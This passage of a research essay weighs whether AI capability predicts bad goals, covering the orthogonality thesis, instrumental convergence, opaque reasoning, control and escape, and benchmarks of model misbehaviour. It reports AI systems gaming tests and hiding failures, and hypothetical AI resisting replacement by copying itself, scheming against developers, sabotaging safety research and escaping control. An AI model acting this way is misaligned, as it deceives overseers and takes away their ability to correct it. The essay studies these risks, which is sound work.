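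- **Independence:** learning how intelligent a system is leaves the probabilities of its goals unchanged. Step 4 requires this claim, and arguments about possible minds cannot establish it.

Independence between intelligence and goals means only that intelligence does not change the odds of misalignment. If 20% of weak systems are misaligned, then 20% of strong systems are too. Some people combine independence with the assumption that an AI's goals are like a random draw from all possible goals. Because very few possible goals are compatible with human survival, they conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly be misaligned. This near certainty comes entirely from the random-draw assumption, and developers do not choose goals at random.

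The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but it is easy to misread it as saying that the two are independent. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) correctly explain that the thesis does not claim statistical independence and would be true even if more intelligent systems tended to be better aligned. Later in the same discussion, however, they write that, given the thesis, knowing how intelligent an AI agent is should provide "no diagnostic information" about its goals, which would be true only if intelligence and goals were independent.

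*Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper arguing that wisdom and intelligence are different properties, comes close to making the same mistake. It treats artificial general intelligence as a claim about capability that leaves open which goals a system pursues. This is correct as a point about definitions, but learning that a real system has reached human level may also reveal something about how its developers trained it. *Architectural Wisdom* adds that faults such as sycophancy have persisted while language models have become much more capable. This is some evidence that capability does not automatically remove such faults, but a fault can persist while becoming more or less common.

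### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems, 200 misaligned and 800 aligned. A system picked at random has a 20% probability of being misaligned. That system then reaches human level on a benchmark. How much this should change the estimate depends on how often misaligned and aligned systems reach that score. The table shows three possibilities, with invented numbers.

| Misaligned systems reaching the score | Aligned systems reaching the score | Likelihood ratio | Share of high scorers that are misaligned |
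|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (80 systems) | 40% (320 systems) | 1 | 20% |
| 60% (120 systems) | 40% (320 systems) | 1.5 | 27% |
| 40% (80 systems) | 60% (480 systems) | 0.67 | 14% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times as likely the score is from a misaligned system as from an aligned one. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be written in terms of odds:

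odds after the score = odds before the score × likelihood ratio

A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If aligned and misaligned systems are equally likely to get the score, the probability stays at 20%. If a misaligned system is 1.5 times as likely to get it, the odds rise to 0.375, or a probability of about 27%.

Every row has both aligned and misaligned systems among its high scorers and among its low scorers. Possibility therefore holds in all three rows, and the thesis gives no reason to prefer one row to another. Independence holds only in the top row.

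Even a real correlation between capability and misalignment might not change the estimated probability of misalignment much. For a capability score to raise that estimate from 20% to 50%, a misaligned system would have to be four times as likely as an aligned one to get that score. For the score to raise the estimate from 20% to 90%, the misaligned system would have to be 36 times as likely to get it. Someone who is nearly sure an advanced system is misaligned must have got most of that confidence from something other than its score.

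Not knowing the likelihood ratio can have the same effect as a ratio of 1. If someone thinks the middle and bottom rows of the table are equally likely to be correct, the average chance of reaching the score is 50% for both kinds of system, so their estimate stays at 20%. They would be right not to treat the score as evidence about goals for now, but could change their mind after learning which row was correct. Someone who believed the thesis guaranteed independence would see no reason to investigate which row was correct.

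### Why real systems might show a correlation

The same company usually determines both what a system can do and how it behaves. It chooses the data, what to reward in training, and how much work to put into safety. If these decisions affect both ability and goals, the two can be correlated even if neither causes the other.

Suppose two developers each build 100 systems. Developer A is skilled and careful, so 90 of its systems reach human level and 10 are misaligned. Developer B is less skilled and less careful, so 30 of its systems reach human level and 30 are misaligned. Within each developer's systems, aligned and misaligned ones are equally likely to reach human level. Across both developers, 40 of the 200 systems (20%) are misaligned. But of the 120 systems that reach human level, only 18 (15%) are misaligned, 9 from each developer. Reaching human level is mildly reassuring because a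 system that does so is more likely to have come from Developer A.

Now suppose that Developer A gets its high scores by rewarding results so aggressively that its systems learn bad habits, and 30 of its systems are misaligned, compared with 10 of Developer B's. The overall share is still 20%, but 30 of the 120 high scorers are now misaligned, or 25%. In both cases, someone who knew which developer built a system would learn nothing more about its goals from its score. The score was useful only as evidence of how the system was trained, so examining the training directly is better where possible.

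More capable deployed models reportedly tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. Myers and Everett credit safety training, which developers carry out deliberately and at great expense, and point out that models without it do not show the same alignment. If they are right, the correlation could disappear when companies cut their spending on safety, or when someone removes the safety training from a model that is free to download.

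In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) considers whether reinforcement learning might also connect ability and goals more directly. In this method, a system gets a numerical reward for some outcomes and learns to obtain more of it. Dung argues that current methods show something like orthogonality, because developers can train a system to do extremely well on almost any reward they specify. Some systems trained on video games became highly skilled at getting a reward that nobody would consider a sensible goal. They learned to move in circles indefinitely, collecting points without playing the game as intended.

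Dung leaves open whether this extends to broad ability. A reward for collecting points in one game would not teach a system chemistry, law and programming. If only certain kinds of reward can produce a system that solves a wide range of real problems, then broad ability puts some limits on the rewards and, indirectly, on the goals. A human-level score across many fields would then rule out some training histories, but not misalignment, since a system could learn many useful tasks and still acquire an aim its developers did not intend.

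*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is inseparable from values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, a brilliant system with a bizarre goal is highly unrealistic. This is a reason to doubt that intelligence and values are independent, at least for evolved minds, but it does not show that such a system is impossible. The argument is also not obviously reassuring, since values that come from a need to survive may conflict with the interests of others.

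Bostrom thought that goals could be predicted even if the thesis is true, and he described three ways to do it. The first is through design. If developers can reliably give a system the goal they choose, we can expect it to pursue that goal, and to be more resourceful the more intelligent it is. The second is through inheritance. A digital copy of a particular human brain might keep that person's motives even after later improvements made it superintelligent, although copying or improving it could also corrupt them. The third is instrumental convergence, which predicts the means a system will seek when its final goals are unknown.

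Neither design nor inheritance lets us firmly predict the goals of today's models. Developers choose what to reward, but as Armstrong warned, they may instil exactly the goal they specified and only later realise they wanted something else. Language models learn from human writing, which is a much looser kind of inheritance than copying a brain, and that writing includes murderous motives as well as good ones. Still, predicting goals by either route means looking at who built the system, what they wanted and what they built it from, and a benchmark score is at best an indirect sign of these.

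In an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong proposed a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which says that people should treat almost any goal as possible for a future superintelligence as long as they do not know how anyone will build it. As they learned more about the methods and the designers, the range of likely goals would narrow. He expected the thesis to have "pretty much" collapsed in practice by the time the first such systems were about to be built. The likely outcomes would then be the goals the designers wanted or a few particular ways of getting them wrong. On this account, appealing to the whole space of possible goals makes less sense in 2026, when people can study how developers train their models, than it did in 2012.

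### Whether the risk argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Some critics say that the thesis cannot be used in an argument for catastrophic risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion that AI threatens human survival does not follow.

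They argue that in the premise about control, superintelligence must be general intelligence like ours, only greater. Humans can ask whether a goal is worth having, and sometimes change it for ethical reasons. A superintelligence that surpasses us in everything should be able to do this too, so it is no longer obvious that it could keep just any goal. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end.

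Müller and Cannon also consider whether instrumental intelligence alone could be dangerous. Chess programs play far better than any person, but they know nothing about the world beyond the board. To become a threat, such a program would have to realise that its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology also affect its chances of winning. Müller and Cannon think that a system able to realise this should also be able to consider whether some things matter more than winning. They see no good reason why it could realise that being switched off would stop it winning, but not that killing people is bad.

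In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could think about whether killing people is bad, but being able to consider a statement doesn't mean concluding that it is true. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", which is the only standard the system cares about, killing people is not bad when it leaves the number of wins unchanged. If "bad" means something else, such as causing suffering, the system could agree that killing people is bad and remain indifferent.

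Häggström uses the same reasoning to explain why such a system would rarely change its final goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether to preserve ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. One exception is that a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it could find, but offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopted the new goal. The maximiser would then switch, because that would produce more paperclips.

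This answers the charge that the argument needs two kinds of intelligence. The argument still depends on the system having a fixed final goal against which it judges everything else. Häggström admits that his reasoning here is somewhat circular, because whether a very intelligent system could have such a goal is part of the dispute. He suggests that people change their goals more easily because they do not clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI system like this might also revise its goals, for better or worse.

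Müller and Cannon's objection, if correct, would make capability informative about goals. If general intelligence tended to make a system reflect on and improve its goals, a high score on a sufficiently broad test would be evidence of good goals. Müller and Cannon also do not dismiss the danger. They allow that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that they may have made a mistake somewhere.

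### Whether great intelligence would find and follow moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2023) uses this position to argue against the orthogonality thesis. It argues that a superintelligence could discover difficult truths of mathematics, so it should also be able to discover that happiness is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. If it were fully rational, it would then act on the discovery, just as Parfit's man would start to care about Tuesdays.

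The post opens with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot regard education as a means of moral improvement. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, but not to the claim that high intelligence can coexist with bad goals, since education could improve most people and still leave some highly educated villains. Armstrong makes a similar point with scientists, whose characters have ranged from the humanitarian Charles Darwin to Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime biological weapons programme. Such examples show that human-level intelligence does not guarantee decency, though they cannot show that intelligence and morality are uncorrelated.

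Häggström lists three conditions that must hold for the realist's argument to show that every superintelligence would be good: there must be objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel it to act accordingly. Philosophers disagree about all three. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. This level of disagreement suggests that nobody should rely on the combination of realism and internalism for safety, although a survey of philosophers does not give the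 probability that a view is true.

Dung argues that even a strong form of internalism would not rule out a dangerous superintelligence. A professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no motivation to behave well. A strong internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that the professor is not making genuine moral judgements when he calls something wrong. Likewise, a superintelligence might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply only that its statement was not a sincere moral judgement.

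Another version of the objection concerns learning. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Systems that became highly intelligent would then usually acquire moral abilities too. Dung replies that being able to reason about morality is not the same as being motivated to act morally. If he is right, a highly intelligent system could still be indifferent to morality. Railton's suggestion might still affect how common such systems are, and nobody can settle how common they are by analysing the concept of intelligence.

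A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that perhaps a system needs philosophical ability to improve itself beyond some level, and that this ability reliably leads it to one particular goal. Armstrong answered that nobody knows enough to call this likely, and the commenter replied that nobody knows enough to call it very unlikely. Both claims seem right, but the idea applies only to systems above that unknown level, so it gives no reason to expect good goals from a system that has just matched human experts on a science test.

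Even a superintelligence with morally correct goals might be disastrous for humans. Häggström points to a scenario from Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence*, in which the correct morality is to maximise pleasure. Human brains are probably far from the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so a superintelligence that followed this morality perfectly would have reason to replace humans with something that produced it more efficiently.

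### What a high score shows about goals

The thesis is still useful as a warning despite these objections. Nobody has shown that intelligence guarantees good goals, and there are good arguments that a highly capable system could have terrible ones. A developer therefore cannot treat a system's great ability in science or law as a reason to trust it with more power.

Nine studies by Myers and Everett, with 3,895 participants, suggest that people need this warning. In two of the pilot studies, participants who read an optimistic account of how intelligent AI would become rated future AI as more moral and trustworthy, but also as more dangerous. In two others, participants rated an AI similar to current models, then read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence. They then rated it as more moral, although the description had mentioned only its intelligence. Myers and Everett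 fear that inferring morality from intelligence leads to misplaced trust. They add that the judgement may be roughly correct at present, if safety training has made the more capable models better behaved, but that people would be making it for the wrong reason.

The orthogonality thesis also does not support inferring bad goals from high capability. A paperclip maximiser and a system that wanted exactly what its developers wanted could both score highly on a science test, and the possibility of both does not make the first more likely. A record score may still be bad news, because a more capable system could do more harm if it were misaligned. But treating the score as a sign of bad goals requires evidence that misaligned systems reach such scores more often than aligned ones.

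## Why danger might grow with capability

A system with bad goals could do more harm if it were more capable. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues that this is only one of three ways in which capability raises the risk. More capable systems may also be more likely to be egregiously misaligned, and people will use them more and let them do more. Each of the three affects a different part of the risk: the probability that a system is able to cause a catastrophe, that it is misaligned, and that it has the opportunity.

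### Why more capable systems could be misaligned more often

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it or have another model do so. Suppose a model in training planned to behave well only until it was released. It would have to work out that it was in training, what its developers wanted to see, and when it would be safe to act differently. If it needed to write these thoughts down, its developers might notice them and retrain it.

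A model that could reason without writing anything down would leave no trace for developers to read. Researchers call this opaque reasoning. Greenblatt argues that systems with more powerful opaque reasoning are more likely to become egregiously misaligned without anyone detecting it or training it out. He expects opaque reasoning to improve as models become more capable, but he is unsure how it will relate to the reasoning that models write down.

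How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down depends partly on its architecture. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers to produce one token (a word or part of a word), then repeat the process with that token added. A long chain of reasoning in which each step needs the previous result therefore has to pass through the written tokens. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the longest chain of computation a model can do between one readable step and the next. The measure counts only simple operations that must happen one after another. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results.

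They calculated upper limits on this depth for four models in Google's Gemma 3 family. The limit is 4,490 steps for the smallest model, which has about 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters, but the limit on its opaque reasoning is only 2.6 times as high. Their automated calculations also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have less depth than models that use all of them.

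Other architectures could allow far more opaque reasoning. A recurrent network carries its internal state from one token to the next without turning it into words. If L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of values in the internal state, then opaque serial depth grows at most in proportion to:

Transformer: L × (log T + log D)

Recurrent network: (L + T) × log D

With 60 layers, 5,000 values and 100,000 tokens, a transformer gets about 1,700 sequential steps and a recurrent network about 1.2 million, leaving out constant factors and using logarithms to base 2. The recurrent network's extra steps could matter for scheming against developers, because complexity theorists believe some planning problems need many sequential steps, however much computation runs in parallel.

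*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), which Greenblatt co-authored, proposes a stricter rule for what counts as readable. The model must have learned its outputs from material people can understand, and developers must not have added outputs that lack a meaning people can understand or turned the text into a code for internal states. By this measure, opaque serial depth has grown slowly in recent years among models that are free to download. The paper also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as in GPT-4. If he is right, OpenAI made its models much more capable with little change in this source of opaque reasoning.

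Developers can calculate this depth before they train a model, so it can help them decide what to build. But it measures only how much room a model has for opaque reasoning, not how well the model uses it. Further training could also make the chain of thought illegible without changing the depth. And a shallow model trained on the outputs of a deeper one might learn skills it could not have developed alone, such as hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

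Greenblatt also expects capability to come increasingly from long-horizon reinforcement learning, which he thinks makes misalignment more likely. In this kind of training, a system works on a task for many steps and is rewarded based on the result. If it earns more reward by getting extra permissions, avoiding interruptions or misleading whoever checks its work, the training strengthens those habits along with useful skills. The training may also teach the system to care about results far in the future, which a plan to deceive developers for months would require.

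Opaque reasoning and long-horizon training are ways a system can get its capability, so two equally capable systems could differ in both. For example, two systems that can each complete a day's programming work might get the same benchmark scores, even though one reasons in plain English and learned mainly from human writing, while the other reasons in internal states and learned from thousands of long simulated projects. Greenblatt's argument gives much more reason to worry about the second. Capability is a sign of this danger only to the extent that companies need the riskier methods to reach higher scores.

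Misalignment may also become less likely as systems become more capable. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that the standard examples of systems learning the wrong goal often involve very simple systems. One was trained to open chests with keys and learned to collect keys for their own sake. A system that had learned from almost every area of human knowledge would be less likely to do this. Thorstad also asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do, since a deceptive system would give the same answer.

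*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, down from the 25% its author might have guessed in 2022. One reason for the lower estimate is that the human writing a model first learned from may continue to shape its reasoning strongly, even over many steps. If so, a model could become more capable by thinking for longer without becoming much more likely to scheme. The post does not offer the same reassurance about vastly superhuman systems.

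### Why more capable systems get more opportunities

Companies do not use current AI systems in many high-stakes settings, mostly because the systems are not good enough. Where companies do use them, they usually limit what the systems can do and have people check the work if mistakes would be serious. Greenblatt expects this to change because letting powerful systems run autonomously on a massive scale will be so productive. If an AI can do the work of a hundred engineers, having people review everything it does would waste much of the benefit. Running systems this way makes it more likely that a misaligned one will have the opportunity to cause a catastrophe, even if its goals stay the same.

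Wider use also gives rare failures more chances to happen. Suppose a misaligned system finds a serious gap in its monitoring once per million tasks. If it does 100,000 tasks a year, it has about a 10% chance of finding at least one gap that year. If it does 10 million, it will find ten on average.

The link between capability and opportunity is not fully reliable, because it depends on human decisions. One company could keep its best model in a sealed environment while another gives a much weaker model control of a chemical plant. Access also usually lags behind capability. Benchmark scores come out when a company releases a model, but customers may take months to trust it with important work. A high score is therefore better evidence of the access a system will soon have than of the access it has now.

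### Why more capable systems could do more harm

Most obviously, a more capable misaligned system is more likely to be able to cause a catastrophe. How capable it would need to be depends on what it has to do. Greenblatt distinguishes between sabotage by a system that is still doing its assigned job, escape from its developers' control, and a takeover of the world.

While doing its assigned job, an AI system could slowly weaken a company's computer security or carefully sabotage its safety research. Sabotaged research could also make later systems more likely to be misaligned, for example if it led developers to believe that a faulty training method works. A system could do this damage without being able to take over the world itself.

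Escape may require more skill, and how much skill it takes depends on the defences. Control techniques, which are safeguards meant to work even if a system is misaligned, can raise the capability needed to escape. If a company's monitoring improves faster than its models' ability to evade it, newer models could be less able to escape than older ones despite scoring higher on benchmarks.

A system that escaped would still have to outcompete humans to take over. Greenblatt thinks this would require very high capability even if the company were as reckless as possible and escape were easy. A system could therefore be dangerous long before it could take over, and evidence that it could escape would not show that it could win a conflict with humanity.

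### One researcher's estimates

Greenblatt gives rough numbers for how these changes might combine. He guesses that, if companies did little about the risk, AIs that make AI research and development three times as fast would pose a risk as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. His guess rises to about 5% for AIs that make it ten times as fast, and to 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully, so that humans no longer add much.

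"As bad as" means that he would trade the risk for that chance of takeover, so the figures can include lesser harms. The figures are for a company that makes no specific effort to address egregious misalignment that isn't obvious, though it still takes measures that are useful for other reasons. With good safeguards, the risk could be much lower.

These figures are Greenblatt's own judgement, not experimental results. He calls them very uncertain and says they depend heavily on the exact properties of the systems. They also rest on his best guesses about how developers will build the systems and what access they will grant them. Knowing only that a system makes research ten times as fast is therefore not enough to infer a 5% risk.

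The steep rise between the estimates is more plausible than any single estimate. The estimated risk at tenfold acceleration is 20 times the risk at threefold, but because the risk is the product of three probabilities, each would have to increase only about 2.7 times to produce that rise. Several years in which capability rose and little went wrong would therefore be weak evidence that the next few years would be equally safe.

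Greenblatt also thinks egregious misalignment will probably become more than 5% likely substantially before the overall risk is as bad as a 3% chance of takeover. There could therefore be a period when some systems aim to undermine their developers but lack the skill or access to do much damage. Developers might catch such systems and learn from them. He is less confident in this order if chains of thought remain readable, because egregious misalignment might then become plausible only when capability and affordances are already very high. He thinks the risk would generally be lower in that case.

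"Trustedness evaluations" are capability tests for whether a system could plausibly be egregiously misaligned. Greenblatt expects systems to start failing these tests before the risk is large. He thinks that by the time it is large, the systems will be so obviously powerful that it will be much easier to persuade people to worry. He therefore considers the tests less important for warning people, but still useful for deciding which weaker models developers can trust when they set up controls on stronger ones.

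### Predicting behaviour without knowing the goals

A more general reason to expect danger to grow with capability is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means. If this is true, we could use a system's capability to help predict its behaviour even without knowing its final goals.

Bostrom gives self-preservation as an example. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. He compares this to filing a tax return, which few people have any urge to do, but which saves them from trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

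An agent also has a reason to preserve its goals. The paperclip maximiser, for example, would refuse to switch to preserving ecosystems. Bostrom thinks that for software this motive is even more basic than survival, since a program could let one copy of itself be deleted if another copy would continue its work. He allows that an agent might still change its goals to make others trust it, for instance by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake and letting them verify the change.

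Bostrom claims that predicting an agent's behaviour from what would help it achieve its goals becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent, because it is more likely to recognise what would help. Suppose a system controls a factory and its final goal is to produce as many parts as possible. A weak version runs the machines. A more capable version might realise that the managers plan to replace it, that its replacement would make fewer parts, and that it could prevent this by copying itself elsewhere. Both versions have the same final goal, but only the more capable one sees a reason to resist the managers. If "misaligned" means that a system would attempt something catastrophic if it saw a way to do so, greater capability could make a system misaligned without changing its final goal.

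### Why useful things may not be worth pursuing

Bostrom argues from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do. Thorstad separates this into three claims. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

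Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state may want power without wanting to destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want some power, but not enough to seek human extinction.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that pursuing something has drawbacks even when having it would be useful. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Some people have suggested to him that pursuing resources and technology would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence, so it would be more willing to pursue them. He replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so nobody can know what a superintelligence would consider a drawback without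 knowing its desires.

This reply is only partly convincing, because an AI's chance of gaining power rises with its capability. If a system has some use for power, a better chance of success can make an attempt worthwhile that would have been foolish before. This could happen even if the system were strongly averse to taking time away from its main task at every level of capability.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. Thorstad examines a well-known 2021 attempt by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In one of their examples, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Each room leads to several possible futures, while shutdown leads to only one. Of all the ways to arrange a given set of rewards among these states, more make it best to enter a room than to shut down.

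Thorstad objects that an agent acts on its actual rewards, not on shuffled versions of them. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only do things like count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. So either developers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland, or counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do. The second seems more likely, since an intelligent agent would probably notice that Dreamland was much the same as being switched off.

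### What can be proved about random goals

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has desires drawn at random from all possible desires, with no outcome favoured in advance. He proves that if Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. So she is no more likely to choose the action that brings more resources or technology than the other one.

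He does find three biases in more complicated decisions. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. In one example with three actions, Sia has a 38% chance of choosing one and a 29% chance of choosing another because their consequences differ in predictability. This bias does not clearly favour gaining power, because a smarter Sia with new technology might face a less predictable future.

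Sia's second bias is towards keeping her current desires. Suppose she can keep them and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes, and changing them leaves one. If she is equally likely to prefer any of the three outcomes, there is a two-in-three chance that she will keep her desires. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

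Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require even that an agent preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue one of its own goals, they say, because the goal is no longer its own. But a system could still tend to protect its goals even if rationality does not require it to. Gallow's result requires only that Sia judge a change to her desires by the desires she has when she makes the choice.

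The third bias in Gallow's results is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she is equally likely to want any of them most, she will refuse the first prize nine times in ten. This differs from a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Because roulette could lead to many more choices, a Sia with random desires would be much more likely to play it at first than to take the safe option.

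Gallow concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. An action can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. His results don't rule out that real AI systems will seek power because of the particular desires they acquire in training.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to Bostrom. He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. He proves that if one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. It can never do worse there, and some goals will make the extra options valuable. If the position expands the agent's range of outcomes in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose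 it, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes.

With some simplification, these results apply to survival and information. An agent that survives could still do nothing, which would lead to the same outcome as if it had died, and an agent that learns something for free can ignore it. Tarsney admits that real choices are rarely so clear, because most actions open up some possibilities and close off others.

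He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with random goals would choose. For example, an agent might have to choose between two positions, with the same four possible outcomes in each. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest would choose the first, because it could rule out the outcome it hates. An agent that wants only one outcome would choose the second, because a half is better than a third. Predicting the choice therefore requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

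Gallow and Tarsney differ mainly in what they allow an agent to care about. Gallow's Sia can care about how she achieves something as well as the result. For example, she might prefer to keep calculating digits of π rather than stop to turn humanity into raw materials, even if stopping would let her calculate more digits later. Tarsney leaves such preferences out of his proofs. He accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might never do it, but thinks that someone who knew nothing about the agent's goals should consider an attraction to power just as likely. That assumption would not be reasonable for a model whose developers had successfully trained it to avoid seizing power.

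Tarsney's most important result for capability is that no position could be better than absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, for an agent that cares only about outcomes. Something close to absolute power would be almost as attractive, unless the agent could expect nearly as much without it or getting it required giving up too much. Instrumental convergence therefore predicts more about systems capable enough to have a good chance of dominating the world. It may predict little about systems that are one force among many, in a world where seeking power is risky and nobody can get much of it.

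Even then, an agent could gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order, and nobody is worse off. But agents that want different things and refuse to give way cannot all have this power, so a system whose aims conflict with ours might have to disempower us to get it. Tarsney points out that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals or that aligning them will be difficult.

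## Whether misbehaviour rises or falls as models improve

Greenblatt expects more capable systems to be misaligned more often, while Thorstad gives reasons to expect the opposite. Researchers can test part of this dispute by giving many models the same opportunities to misbehave and checking whether the more capable ones do so more or less often. So far they have mostly looked at fairly minor misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming task or hiding a failure from a user. More capable models misbehave more in some studies and less in others, and in several the trend depends on the task or the developer.

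### Studies in which misbehaviour rises

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, so a model that passes them has cheated. It adapts the tasks from two existing benchmarks and measures capability by each model's score on the original version. On the tasks adapted from SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real faults in software projects, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 scored highest on the original benchmark and cheated on 54.0% of the impossible tasks in one version, despite a prompt designed to discourage cheating. Anthropic's models did not fit the trend, as Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

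Larger models may also be easier to corrupt. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on code with security holes, and it began to express violent and power-seeking views when asked unrelated questions. Broad misbehaviour that results from training on one narrow bad habit is called emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 freely downloadable models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, because any extra training can weaken a model's alignment a little. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after being betrayed by someone they trusted. The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure copy wrote about hunting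 the person down and shooting them. Another language model rated every completion from 0 to 10 for alignment, and the difference between the two copies' average ratings measured how much harm the insecure code had done.

This difference tended to increase with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across the 13 models. It was 3.74 points for DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, and close to zero for the smallest. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, the correlation was 0.90.

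An earlier study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters found no significant relation between size and misalignment, though its results leaned towards less misalignment in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that this study had only about a 49% chance of detecting an effect. They also think the two results are compatible, because in their own experiment only models above 200 billion parameters became misaligned consistently, and a study of small models would miss a threshold that high. But if there is such a threshold, their correlation of 0.67 depends on a few very large models. A standard 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.19 to 0.89.

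Parameter count is also a poor measure of capability, since a well-trained small model can outperform an older one many times its size. The experiment measures how a model responds to bad training, not how it behaves as released. On average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure coding skill before the wider misalignment appeared. In five of the seven training runs that produced this misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the skill. A training mistake may do broader damage in a very large model, but a developer who checks for the damage during training can often prevent it.

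### Studies in which misbehaviour falls

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to the core of an operating system. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together. For a database, one visible test might check that the program can join two tables and another that it can group the results, while a hidden test requires both in a single query. *SpecBench* defines the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

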